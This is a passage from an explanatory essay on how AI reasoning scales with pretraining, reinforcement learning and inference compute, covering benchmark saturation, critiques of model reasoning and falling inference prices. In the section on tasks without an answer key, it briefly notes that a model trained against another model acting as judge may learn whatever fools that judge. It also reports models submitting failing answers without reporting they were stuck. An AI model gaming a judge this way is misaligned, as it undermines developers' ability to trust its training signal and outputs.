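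For each model, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially as n grew, as a constant error rate per item would produce. The rate of decline gives each model a characteristic problem size, which for addition was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. Across the five models, this size grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.69 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.85). The best estimates of the exponent for the other tasks also lay between 0 and 1.

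Laber and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns, because each added parameter increases the solvable size by less than the one before. The result is still encouraging for premise 1. Doubling the solvable size takes about 2.7 times as many parameters. If the training text grew at the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, doubling the solvable size would take about 7.5 times the compute (5 to 14 times given the uncertainty), whereas halving the reducible loss takes 49 times the compute.

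Because this is a power law, each further gain of the same size, by this measure, multiplies the required compute by a smaller factor. Going from 100 to 200 numbers would take 7.5 times the compute, from 200 to 300 about 3.2 times, and from 300 to 400 about 2.3 times.

The conversion to compute is only a rough guide. DeepSeek made these five models by training existing models from two families to imitate a much larger one, so the compute actually used to train them doesn't follow the conversion. An ordinary computer program also solves all four tasks perfectly. Larger models use more compute per token, and Laber and colleagues found no strong evidence that they reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

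### What test scores can and cannot show

Most evidence about how well models reason is the percentage of test questions they answer correctly. No score can exceed 100%, so any curve of scores against compute must eventually flatten. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fits such a curve to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On this curve, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points at 1e25 FLOP, 3 points at 1e26 and less than 1 point beyond 1e27. Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI.

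The fit is too weak to support that conclusion. Shukla chose an S-shaped curve, which has to level off, and anchored it on two models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1. Shukla also used 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues as the exponent for compute, but in their law 0.34 is the exponent for model size. The exponent for compute is about 0.155, so the curve may flatten in the wrong place.

Even if the curve is right, a few points of accuracy near the top can matter a great deal. Going from 90% to 92% removes a fifth of the errors, and going from 98% to 99% removes half. If the questions were steps in a chain, that second gain would lengthen the chain a model could finish about half the time from 34 steps to 69. Shukla's small gains and Sinha and colleagues' large ones could therefore describe the same model. But exam questions aren't steps in a chain, so we can't infer from a test score how long a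 task the model can finish.

Lohn's CSET brief, an older forecast, estimated how coding performance rises with spending on training. It used OpenAI's results on 23 problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and assumed that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. On the curve fitted to those results, a $10 million model solves 64% of the problems, a $100 million model 74%, and a trillion-dollar model just over 91%. People had already reached 94.4% on HumanEval by using GPT-4 more cleverly. Lohn calculated that reaching that score through scale alone would have cost more than a quadrillion dollars.

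*Web-Bench* (2025) lists a score of 99.4% for a debugging system built on o1, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming, puts frontier models at 95% or above. No one spent a trillion dollars on a training run to reach these scores. They don't refute Lohn's curve, which held the method fixed, but they show that such a curve can give very inaccurate dates when methods improve.

Some of the improvement on HumanEval may not carry over to other programming. *SwiftEval* (2025) found only a weak link between size and HumanEval score among models with fewer than 70 billion parameters. On new problems in the programming language Swift, the small models' scores dropped significantly, while GPT-4o's fell only from 90.3% to 88.9%. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so familiarity with it could explain why the small models did so well on it.

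As scores approach the maximum, faults in the test start to cause most of the remaining errors. *Vibe Coding* attributes most of the remaining errors on HumanEval to faulty data. Suppose that 3% of a test's questions are faulty, so every answer to them is marked wrong. A model that fails 1% of the sound questions scores 96.0%, and one that fails 0.1% scores 96.9%. The second model could complete reasoning chains ten times as long, but on a test the size of HumanEval their scores would differ by only one or two problems.

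SWE-bench asks models to fix real faults in open-source software, but some of its tests reject correct solutions. According to *Vibe Coding*, the best score was 1.96% when the benchmark appeared in October 2023. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports 97% by September 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a later version with 500 problems. OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on that version in February because of an audit, which Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions.

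That makes about 82 faulty problems. A score of 97% leaves 15 failures, so if the leaderboard used the same tests, the top system passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. It may have happened to write the particular solutions those tests accept. But OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, so part of the score may come from memorization.

Researchers respond to saturated tests by writing harder ones. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) looked at 52 tests and found that at least one family of models had passed 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 60% dated from 2025 and 32% from 2024. Researchers also estimate ability on scales that aren't percentages. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) puts GPT-4 at −0.91 in science, GPT-4o at −0.16 and an open Qwen model from early 2026 at 1.48. These scores are meaningful only relative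 to each other, but they allow comparisons between models that would all score near the top of an older test.

### Two failures that critics reported

Two studies led by researchers at Apple became standard evidence that language models don't really reason. The earlier one, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), took 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic questions, and created 50 new versions of each with different names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models tested, the score on the original questions was above the middle of the range for the new versions, perhaps because the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

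The researchers also added irrelevant remarks to the problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks lowered scores by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

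Luck could explain some of their evidence for fragile reasoning. They cite the spread of scores between versions, with a gap of over 12 points between the best and worst sets for one model and about 15 for another. But with only 100 questions per set, a model with an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly would typically show a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets.

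The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, because chance doesn't explain why models keep subtracting irrelevant numbers. Model size doesn't seem to explain everything either, since GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both lost very little accuracy when the researchers changed only the names and numbers.

The later study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The others involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying people across a river.

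Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current methods may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

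*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose acknowledgments credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests were at fault because the models hit output limits, some puzzles had no solution, and the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Output limits would matter for very large puzzles, since fifteen disks take 32,767 moves and the 64,000-token limit would leave about two tokens per move. But the models began to fail at eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river puzzle with three pairs of people, which can be solved in 11 moves.

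Sinha and colleagues offer a better explanation for the sudden collapse. They think the models knew the plan but made mistakes carrying it out. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even with a constant error rate per move, the share of puzzles solved falls steeply. At 99.7% accuracy per move, a model would solve 68% of puzzles with seven disks, 46% with eight, 22% with nine and 5% with ten.

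A constant error rate can't explain everything, however. Claude got past move 100 with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. In the river puzzle, it managed only about four correct moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large river puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in the training data. If so, more varied training problems might help more than a larger model.

### Gaps that closed

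Newer tests show how quickly a gap can close. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score at launch was about 5% and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection, and the revised tier had 43 problems instead of 50.

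ARC-AGI-3 is a successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles on which o3 did well. It places a model in unfamiliar interactive environments where the model has to work out what to do. People can solve all of these environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a best score of 0.50% for the models available when the benchmark launched in March. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

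| Test | Best score at launch | Score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, later SWE-bench Verified | 1.96% (October 2023) | 97% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.50% (March 2026) | 62.7% |

The starting scores are low partly because people who write new tests look for problems that current models fail. Even so, the later scores show that models now solve kinds of problems that the best systems could not solve a year or two earlier. Faulty questions and leaked answers may explain some of the rise on SWE-bench, but they are less likely to explain the rise on ARC-AGI-3, where the environments were new to the models.

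These scores don't show that compute closed the gaps. The two FrontierMath results came 14 months apart, and at fivefold growth a year, training compute would have risen about 6.5 times in that period. On Lohn's curve for programming, a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of ten points. Either FrontierMath scores rise far more steeply with compute than programming scores do, or other changes caused much of the improvement.

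To find out which, researchers would need a series of models that differ only in compute. The models in this record also differ in training data, RL and how long they reason before answering. More compute may still have been necessary, since OpenAI says Astra came from its largest training run.

One comparison holds the model fixed. On the same day, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3: 62.7%, and 99.9% in a setup with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working text. Astra had no extra training between the two tests, although the second setup may have used more inference compute.

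### Gaps that critics say remain

Mirzadeh et al. and Shojaee et al. both doubt that models can apply a rule reliably to unfamiliar or larger problems. Higher scores on other tests don't settle this, because a model can solve many hard problems and still fail to follow a simple procedure to the end. Shukla doubts that models can be original. In Shukla's view, they retrieve what people already know, and no amount of scaling would let them come up with something like general relativity.

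Other gaps are more ordinary. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* found that scores on ActivityNet and EgoSchema, two video reasoning tests, remained below 80% in 2025 despite the tests' age. *Vibe Coding* reports that models are still far from the human score of 97% on BigCodeBench, another programming test. No model exceeded 44% on *DevBench* (2026), which is based on how developers use AI, but the low scores count as a reasoning gap only if programmers do much better on the same problems.

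A single score can hide how inconsistent a model is. Wan and colleagues ran every model five times on each task. Each model passed between 85% and 92% of the tasks at least once, but the share it passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. Models also rarely report being stuck. In 219 failed runs on the longest chains, they asked for clarification or reported a problem only seven times. In the other runs, they submitted an answer and failed at least one of the grader's checks.

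## What reinforcement learning and longer thinking add

Training compute alone probably doesn't explain how fast models closed the gaps on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have also been able to improve reasoning by doing more reinforcement learning or by letting the model reason for longer. The cost of an equal gain differs between these methods.

### How a checker trains a model

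Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical training loop for mathematics:

1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and 2,048 tokens of solution per attempt.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives the attempt a reward, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
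3. For each attempt, the training algorithm takes the reward and subtracts the average reward of all 16 attempts at that problem. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters so that tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens in attempts with a negative advantage become less probable. The updated model then starts on new problems.

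Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model gets it right in 90% of attempts.

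Nobody shows the model how to reason in this loop. It only finds out which of its own attempts worked.

### Why more tokens help

A language model uses roughly the same compute on every token, about two operations per parameter. It can use more compute on a hard problem by writing more tokens, each of which can build on the ones before it. For example, adding 50 numbers in a single step is hard, but writing down a running total turns the job into 49 easy additions. In Laber and colleagues' addition and list problems, the length of correct answers grew as a power law in problem size.

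RL teaches a model to use this extra room. If attempts that check a step or abandon a dead end are right more often, training makes those habits more common. Attempts can become so long that they destabilise training, so Khatri and colleagues cut long attempts short by inserting a sentence saying that time is up.

In one example Ord examined, RL made a model somewhat better at a fixed length of reasoning. It also let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times longer, and the extra length contributed more of the gain.

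Scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute, and differences in problem difficulty are enough to produce this pattern. If a third of the problems on a test need about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, a third need 10,000 and a third need 100,000, then each tenfold increase in length solves another third. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a more elaborate model, in which reasoning is a partly random walk through a network of skills. The theory covers both a single long chain of reasoning and many separate attempts.

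### Two slopes in OpenAI's charts

OpenAI's chart for o1 plotted scores on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, against RL compute in one panel and inference compute in the other. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, but Ord could see that each covered about a 100-fold range. A later OpenAI chart, from the launch of o3, plotted scores on another version of the contest over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute.

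| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

At 30 points per tenfold increase in inference compute, going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases, or 100 times as much compute. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. The unrounded RL slopes in the table give about 4,300 and 7,400 times.

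As a general rule, RL compute must grow by the square of the factor by which inference compute would have to grow for the same gain. Ten times more RL compute therefore improves performance about as much as using three times more reasoning tokens. Ord checks this against later models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. On two other tests, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This second comparison is weak support because Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred another tenfold increase from the pattern itself.

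Ord published the analysis in October 2025 and later deposited it with the University of Oxford as a non-peer-reviewed preprint, *How well does reinforcement learning scale?* (2025).

### When RL stops being a small cost

Despite this slope, RL was cheap to scale up at first because developers were doing so little of it. If RL uses a fraction r of the pretraining compute, multiplying RL compute by m multiplies the total training cost by (1 + mr) / (1 + r). Each row of the next table has ten times as much RL as the row above, which by Ord's rule adds about 15 points on the AIME.

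| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in RL compute adds 9% to the total training cost. Once RL and pretraining cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and after that the total grows nearly as fast as RL does. Ord estimates that RL compute grew roughly a million-fold up to October 2025 while at most doubling the cost of training. Once spending on the two is equal, RL can't grow that much again for so little added cost.

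Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis claim that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models came from changes made after pretraining, while RL was cheap. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the model's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in RL compute remained.

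### A million times more RL for one GPT step

Ord also estimates how much RL would match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. His answer, about a million times more, depends on three assumptions:

- One GPT step took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
- A model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training. Ord borrows this exchange rate from Epoch AI and from a 2021 study by Andy Jones, who worked with game-playing programs and not language models.
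- RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. This comes from the AIME charts.

A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases, and doubling that number to six gives a millionfold increase. If training compute grew fivefold a year and all of it went to RL, that would take about 8.6 years. Ord compares the millionfold increase to replacing every chip in the data centre that trained Grok 4 with five data centres, each as large as the original.

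He calls the figure an educated guess, and small changes in the assumptions alter it greatly. It would be about 30,000 if RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference instead of twice as many, and 1,000 if RL scaled as well as inference. The calculation also extends a straight line over six tenfold increases, while the longest chart covers four.

RL may be inefficient because it gives the model much less feedback than pretraining does. In pretraining, every token gives the model a correct answer, while in RL an attempt of 14,000 tokens may earn a single verdict of right or wrong. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training from RL than from pretraining. But much of what pretraining teaches has little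 to do with reasoning, while the verdict in RL is about exactly what the developer wants. Counting information therefore makes RL look worse than it is, though nobody knows by how much.

### Epoch's objections

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the evidence is too weak to support a figure like 10,000. The axes have no numbers, the slopes come from a handful of points, and such trends often depend on training details that outsiders don't know. The figure does depend heavily on the slope. An RL slope of 20 points per tenfold increase would turn the 10,000 into 1,000, and a slope of 12 would turn it into 100,000.

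Epoch's more important objection is that better methods can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' comparisons, their method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If OpenAI doubled its slope too, the gain from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more RL compute, the same multiple as for inference. Epoch concedes that these experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. But it thinks that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of its costs, and that better and more varied training tasks have probably helped since.

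Epoch agrees that RL's gains come largely from longer outputs, and that when a model can solve a task by reasoning for longer, more inference is often cheaper. It adds that RL also lets models complete tasks they couldn't do before, however long they reasoned. For those tasks, more inference can't replace RL, and the ratio between the two slopes doesn't apply.

Ord is probably right that, with the RL of 2024 and 2025, a tenfold increase in training compute improved performance less than a tenfold increase in reasoning length did. His figures describe OpenAI's early methods on one contest, and I don't expect them to hold for later methods.

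### A curve with a ceiling

The largest public experiment on RL scaling, by Khatri and colleagues, found a different trend from OpenAI's straight lines. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for a single run on a model with 8 billion parameters. The 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 would supply 400,000 GPU-hours in two hours.

The researchers held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and measured how often the model solved them as compute C increased. They fitted

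R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that are right, R₀ is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

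In one set of comparisons, B was about 2 for the best method. At that value, a model has made 10% of its gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase in compute. Close to the ceiling, halving the remaining distance takes only 1.4 times as much compute, whereas halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes about 49 times as much. With a fixed model and fixed problems, RL therefore approaches its ceiling with relatively little extra compute, after which the developer has to raise the ceiling to get further improvement.

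Several changes did raise the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, and a different formula for the training update also raised it considerably. Longer reasoning (up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) and larger batches slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of that model's RL compute.

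Other changes mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. The clearest example was sending each update to the model while it was still writing attempts, which kept the chips busy. The method of scaling the advantages made little difference.

The division between the two groups isn't clean. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished method, the ceiling hardly changed, and the main effect was lower efficiency. The precision fix, which had helped a lot at first, barely mattered for the smaller model by then but still helped the larger one. They also warn that some methods that look best in short runs fall behind in long ones, so a short trial can lead a developer to choose the wrong method.

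### Straight lines and ceilings in 2026

In April 2026 Meta reported that its Muse Spark model improved linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. This directly fits premise 1, but Meta measured the improvement on the problems it had used for training.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the same runs of a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then extended training to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. The forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

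RL also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then used RL on chess puzzles. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and models pretrained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. They found the same pattern across 14 checkpoints of a single 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on mathematical text.

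This complicates Ord's comparison. He asks how much RL it would take to replace a step in pretraining, but if more pretraining makes RL more productive, a developer does best by increasing both. In the chess models, the best share of compute for RL rose from about 20% to 28% as the total budget grew. OpenAI chose to invest in both stages for GPT-6 Astra, which fits this result, although chess models are very different from Astra.

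Reinforcement learning may have no general scaling law. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained programs at Google DeepMind to play two video games. They rated the programs with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Each tenfold increase in compute added 241 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a program with that lead would win about 80% of its games against one trained with a tenth of the compute. But in one of the games, the best model size sometimes shrank as the compute budget grew. The researchers argue from this that a scaling law need not exist for every task.

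### How much of the bill is RL

The reported ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute varies widely. Khatri and colleagues report that it was 3.75% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and apparently near 100% for Grok 4. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on the consultancy Digital Applied's blog, says the software company Cursor disclosed that RL for its programming model Composer 1.5 used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The post concludes that the same is now true at the leading laboratories, but one programming model isn't enough evidence for that.

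RL also costs more per token than pretraining, and operation counts show only part of the difference. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts eight operations per parameter for each RL token, two to generate it and six to train on it, compared with six for each pretraining token. The chips are also often less busy during RL. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, estimates that its hardware ran at 85% utilisation in continued pretraining but at about 35% in the first stage of RL, with a wide margin of error. At those rates, the same arithmetic takes 2.4 times as much chip time in RL. The developers also set aside 32 more GPUs in each RL stage for a second model that graded the answers.

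### Tasks without an answer key

That second model reflects the main restriction on RL, which is that the training loop needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones millions of times over. Automatic checks exist for mathematics and programming but not for a legal strategy or a research plan. A developer can use another model as the judge, but the model being trained may learn to repeat whatever fools the judge. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which a simple verdict on the final answer takes little compute but teaches little, while models that grade each step teach more but need inference compute of their own.

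New training tasks also take time to make. Epoch AI gives this as one reason OpenAI couldn't quickly scale up the later stages of training for GPT-5. More money can pay more people to write tasks, but it doesn't provide a reliable way to check answers where none exists.

The restriction matters less when skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work, as they sometimes do. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but not all its other skills. A developer therefore can't assume that RL on mathematics will improve a model's planning or general knowledge.

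Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches new reasoning or only makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably. One test is to give the model many attempts and count a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the model can solve a problem within 1,024 attempts before RL, it already had the ability. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL usually raised the single-attempt score but lowered the 1,024-attempt score, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, the single-attempt score rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and the 1,024-attempt score rose from 34% to 51%.

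After RL, Qwen used fewer strategies per problem, 2.7 on average instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the original model. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because one that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

Shen and colleagues' chess experiments show both effects. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it made very improbable correct moves more likely, but it also strengthened wrong ones. For the larger models, more RL hardly changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, while more pretraining often raised it. RL also led the models to consider more alternatives but not to look further ahead, and they still struggled with lines of play longer than five moves.

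## Whether falling costs can take the place of rising spending

RL makes longer reasoning useful, but longer reasoning makes every task more expensive. A new model may therefore solve a problem that no earlier model could and still be too expensive to use. Meanwhile, the tasks that earlier models could do keep getting cheaper. If costs fall quickly enough, reasoning gaps might keep closing even if the budget stops growing. Premise 2, that no cheaper route exists, would then be false even if no one invented a new kind of AI.

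### The hourly cost of an agent

METR, a research organisation, measures the time horizons of AI systems by looking for the longest tasks a model can complete, regardless of cost. It lets each agent keep working until more compute no longer helps, and sometimes well past that point, so the resulting horizons are a poor guide to what the work costs.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, 2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the price of attempting a task at the agent's 50% time horizon, divided by the length of the task. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, so an agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task costs $10 an hour even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and the cost per task both tripled every year, the hourly cost would stay the same. If the cost per task grew faster than the horizon, each record-breaking agent would be more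 expensive relative to a human worker than the one before.

METR had published a chart showing how several models' horizons rise with spending on a task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie along a diagonal. Ord moved such a diagonal towards each model's curve until it just touched. The point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot, gives the model's lowest hourly cost. Below the sweet spot, doubling the spending more than doubles the length of task the model can do, but above it each doubling adds less.

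| Worker | Cheapest hourly cost | Hourly cost on longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 where its curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | | $13 on 45-minute tasks, $120 on two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |

One attempt by o3 at a task as long as its full horizon costs $525 and fails half the time, while the engineer would charge $180 for the same task. A single model's costs can also rise steeply as tasks get longer. GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and about $240 for a two-hour one, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much.

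Across the models, longer horizons went with higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spots and where the curves level off. Ord defined the leveling-off point as where 10% more spending adds only 1% to the horizon. He infers that METR's trend comes partly from growth in inference spending that cannot last, and that practical use of agents will fall further behind the trend over time.

Ord calls this evidence moderate and lists its weaknesses. The chart covers only a few models, and he did not calculate a trend line or plot hourly cost against release date. Some curves jump at the end because the model gave its answer only then, so an apparent plateau may hide continuing progress. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models also seem to be estimates derived from o1, and the real prices could be several times lower. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would cost about $117 an hour at its full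 horizon, roughly the same as the engineer. In a second METR chart, which measures tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models are closer to the others, though longer horizons still go with more tokens.

### The falling price of an old capability

Epoch AI pointed out in its reply to Ord that every model he compared was among the best available when it came out. His figures therefore show what a capability costs when it is new, and the same capability may cost far less a year later.

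In Epoch's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. Each of the newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over eight months, or about fivefold a year. Such savings come partly from distillation, in which developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones. Developers also write better software for running models, buy cheaper chips and teach models to reason more concisely. Epoch's very rough estimate of the overall trend is a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year.

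Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found the same range using a larger set of prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price per token any provider charged. They estimated how fast the price fell at a given score, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

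| Test | Yearly fall in price at a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| A mock version of the AIME | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32 |

The last interval is so wide that the price of fixing software at a given success rate may not have fallen at all. That row is based on only 13 data points. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the three estimates dropped to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

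The same data also support Ord, because the cost of running whichever model had the top score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of a given amount of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

A later Epoch AI report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, puts the fall in price at about 13-fold a year since 2023. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that this is faster than the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on the Portuguese technology site Pplware, gives an example from GPQA Diamond. A model it identifies as o3 scored about 81% at a cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times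 less.

The price of a capability falls more slowly as the capability ages, which the average doesn't show. On the five tests Emberson and Roodman studied, the price of a new performance level fell 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Sustained for a year, the first rate would cut the price by a factor of about 75, and the second by a factor of less than 5. One possible reason, which they did not test, is that the first company to reach a level can charge extra until competitors arrive. Part of the early fall would then come from lower profit margins rather than lower compute use. They also warn that developers may train models specifically for well-known tests, and that customers don't switch to the cheapest model for every task.

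### A price index that finds much less

Economists usually measure inflation using prices from across a market, not just the lowest price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies this approach to language models, using 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 test scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval, 10% to 59%). This is a yearly reduction by a factor of about 1.7, far less than a factor of 5 or 13.

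The whole decline came from better models selling at similar prices, as the average posted price rose by about 7% a year. The decline came in a few steps when new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. When Zhu left out six tests that showed signs of leaked answers, the central estimate of the decline dropped to 29% a year, and its interval included zero.

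Zhu's index falls more slowly partly because it averages over the whole market. But even the lowest price among models above a fixed capability threshold fell only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold Zhu chose. Measuring price per token instead of per finished task probably explains some of the remaining difference. In Epoch's FrontierMath example, the price per token roughly tripled while the cost of the task fell, because the newer model used far fewer tokens. A per-token index would record that improvement as a price increase.

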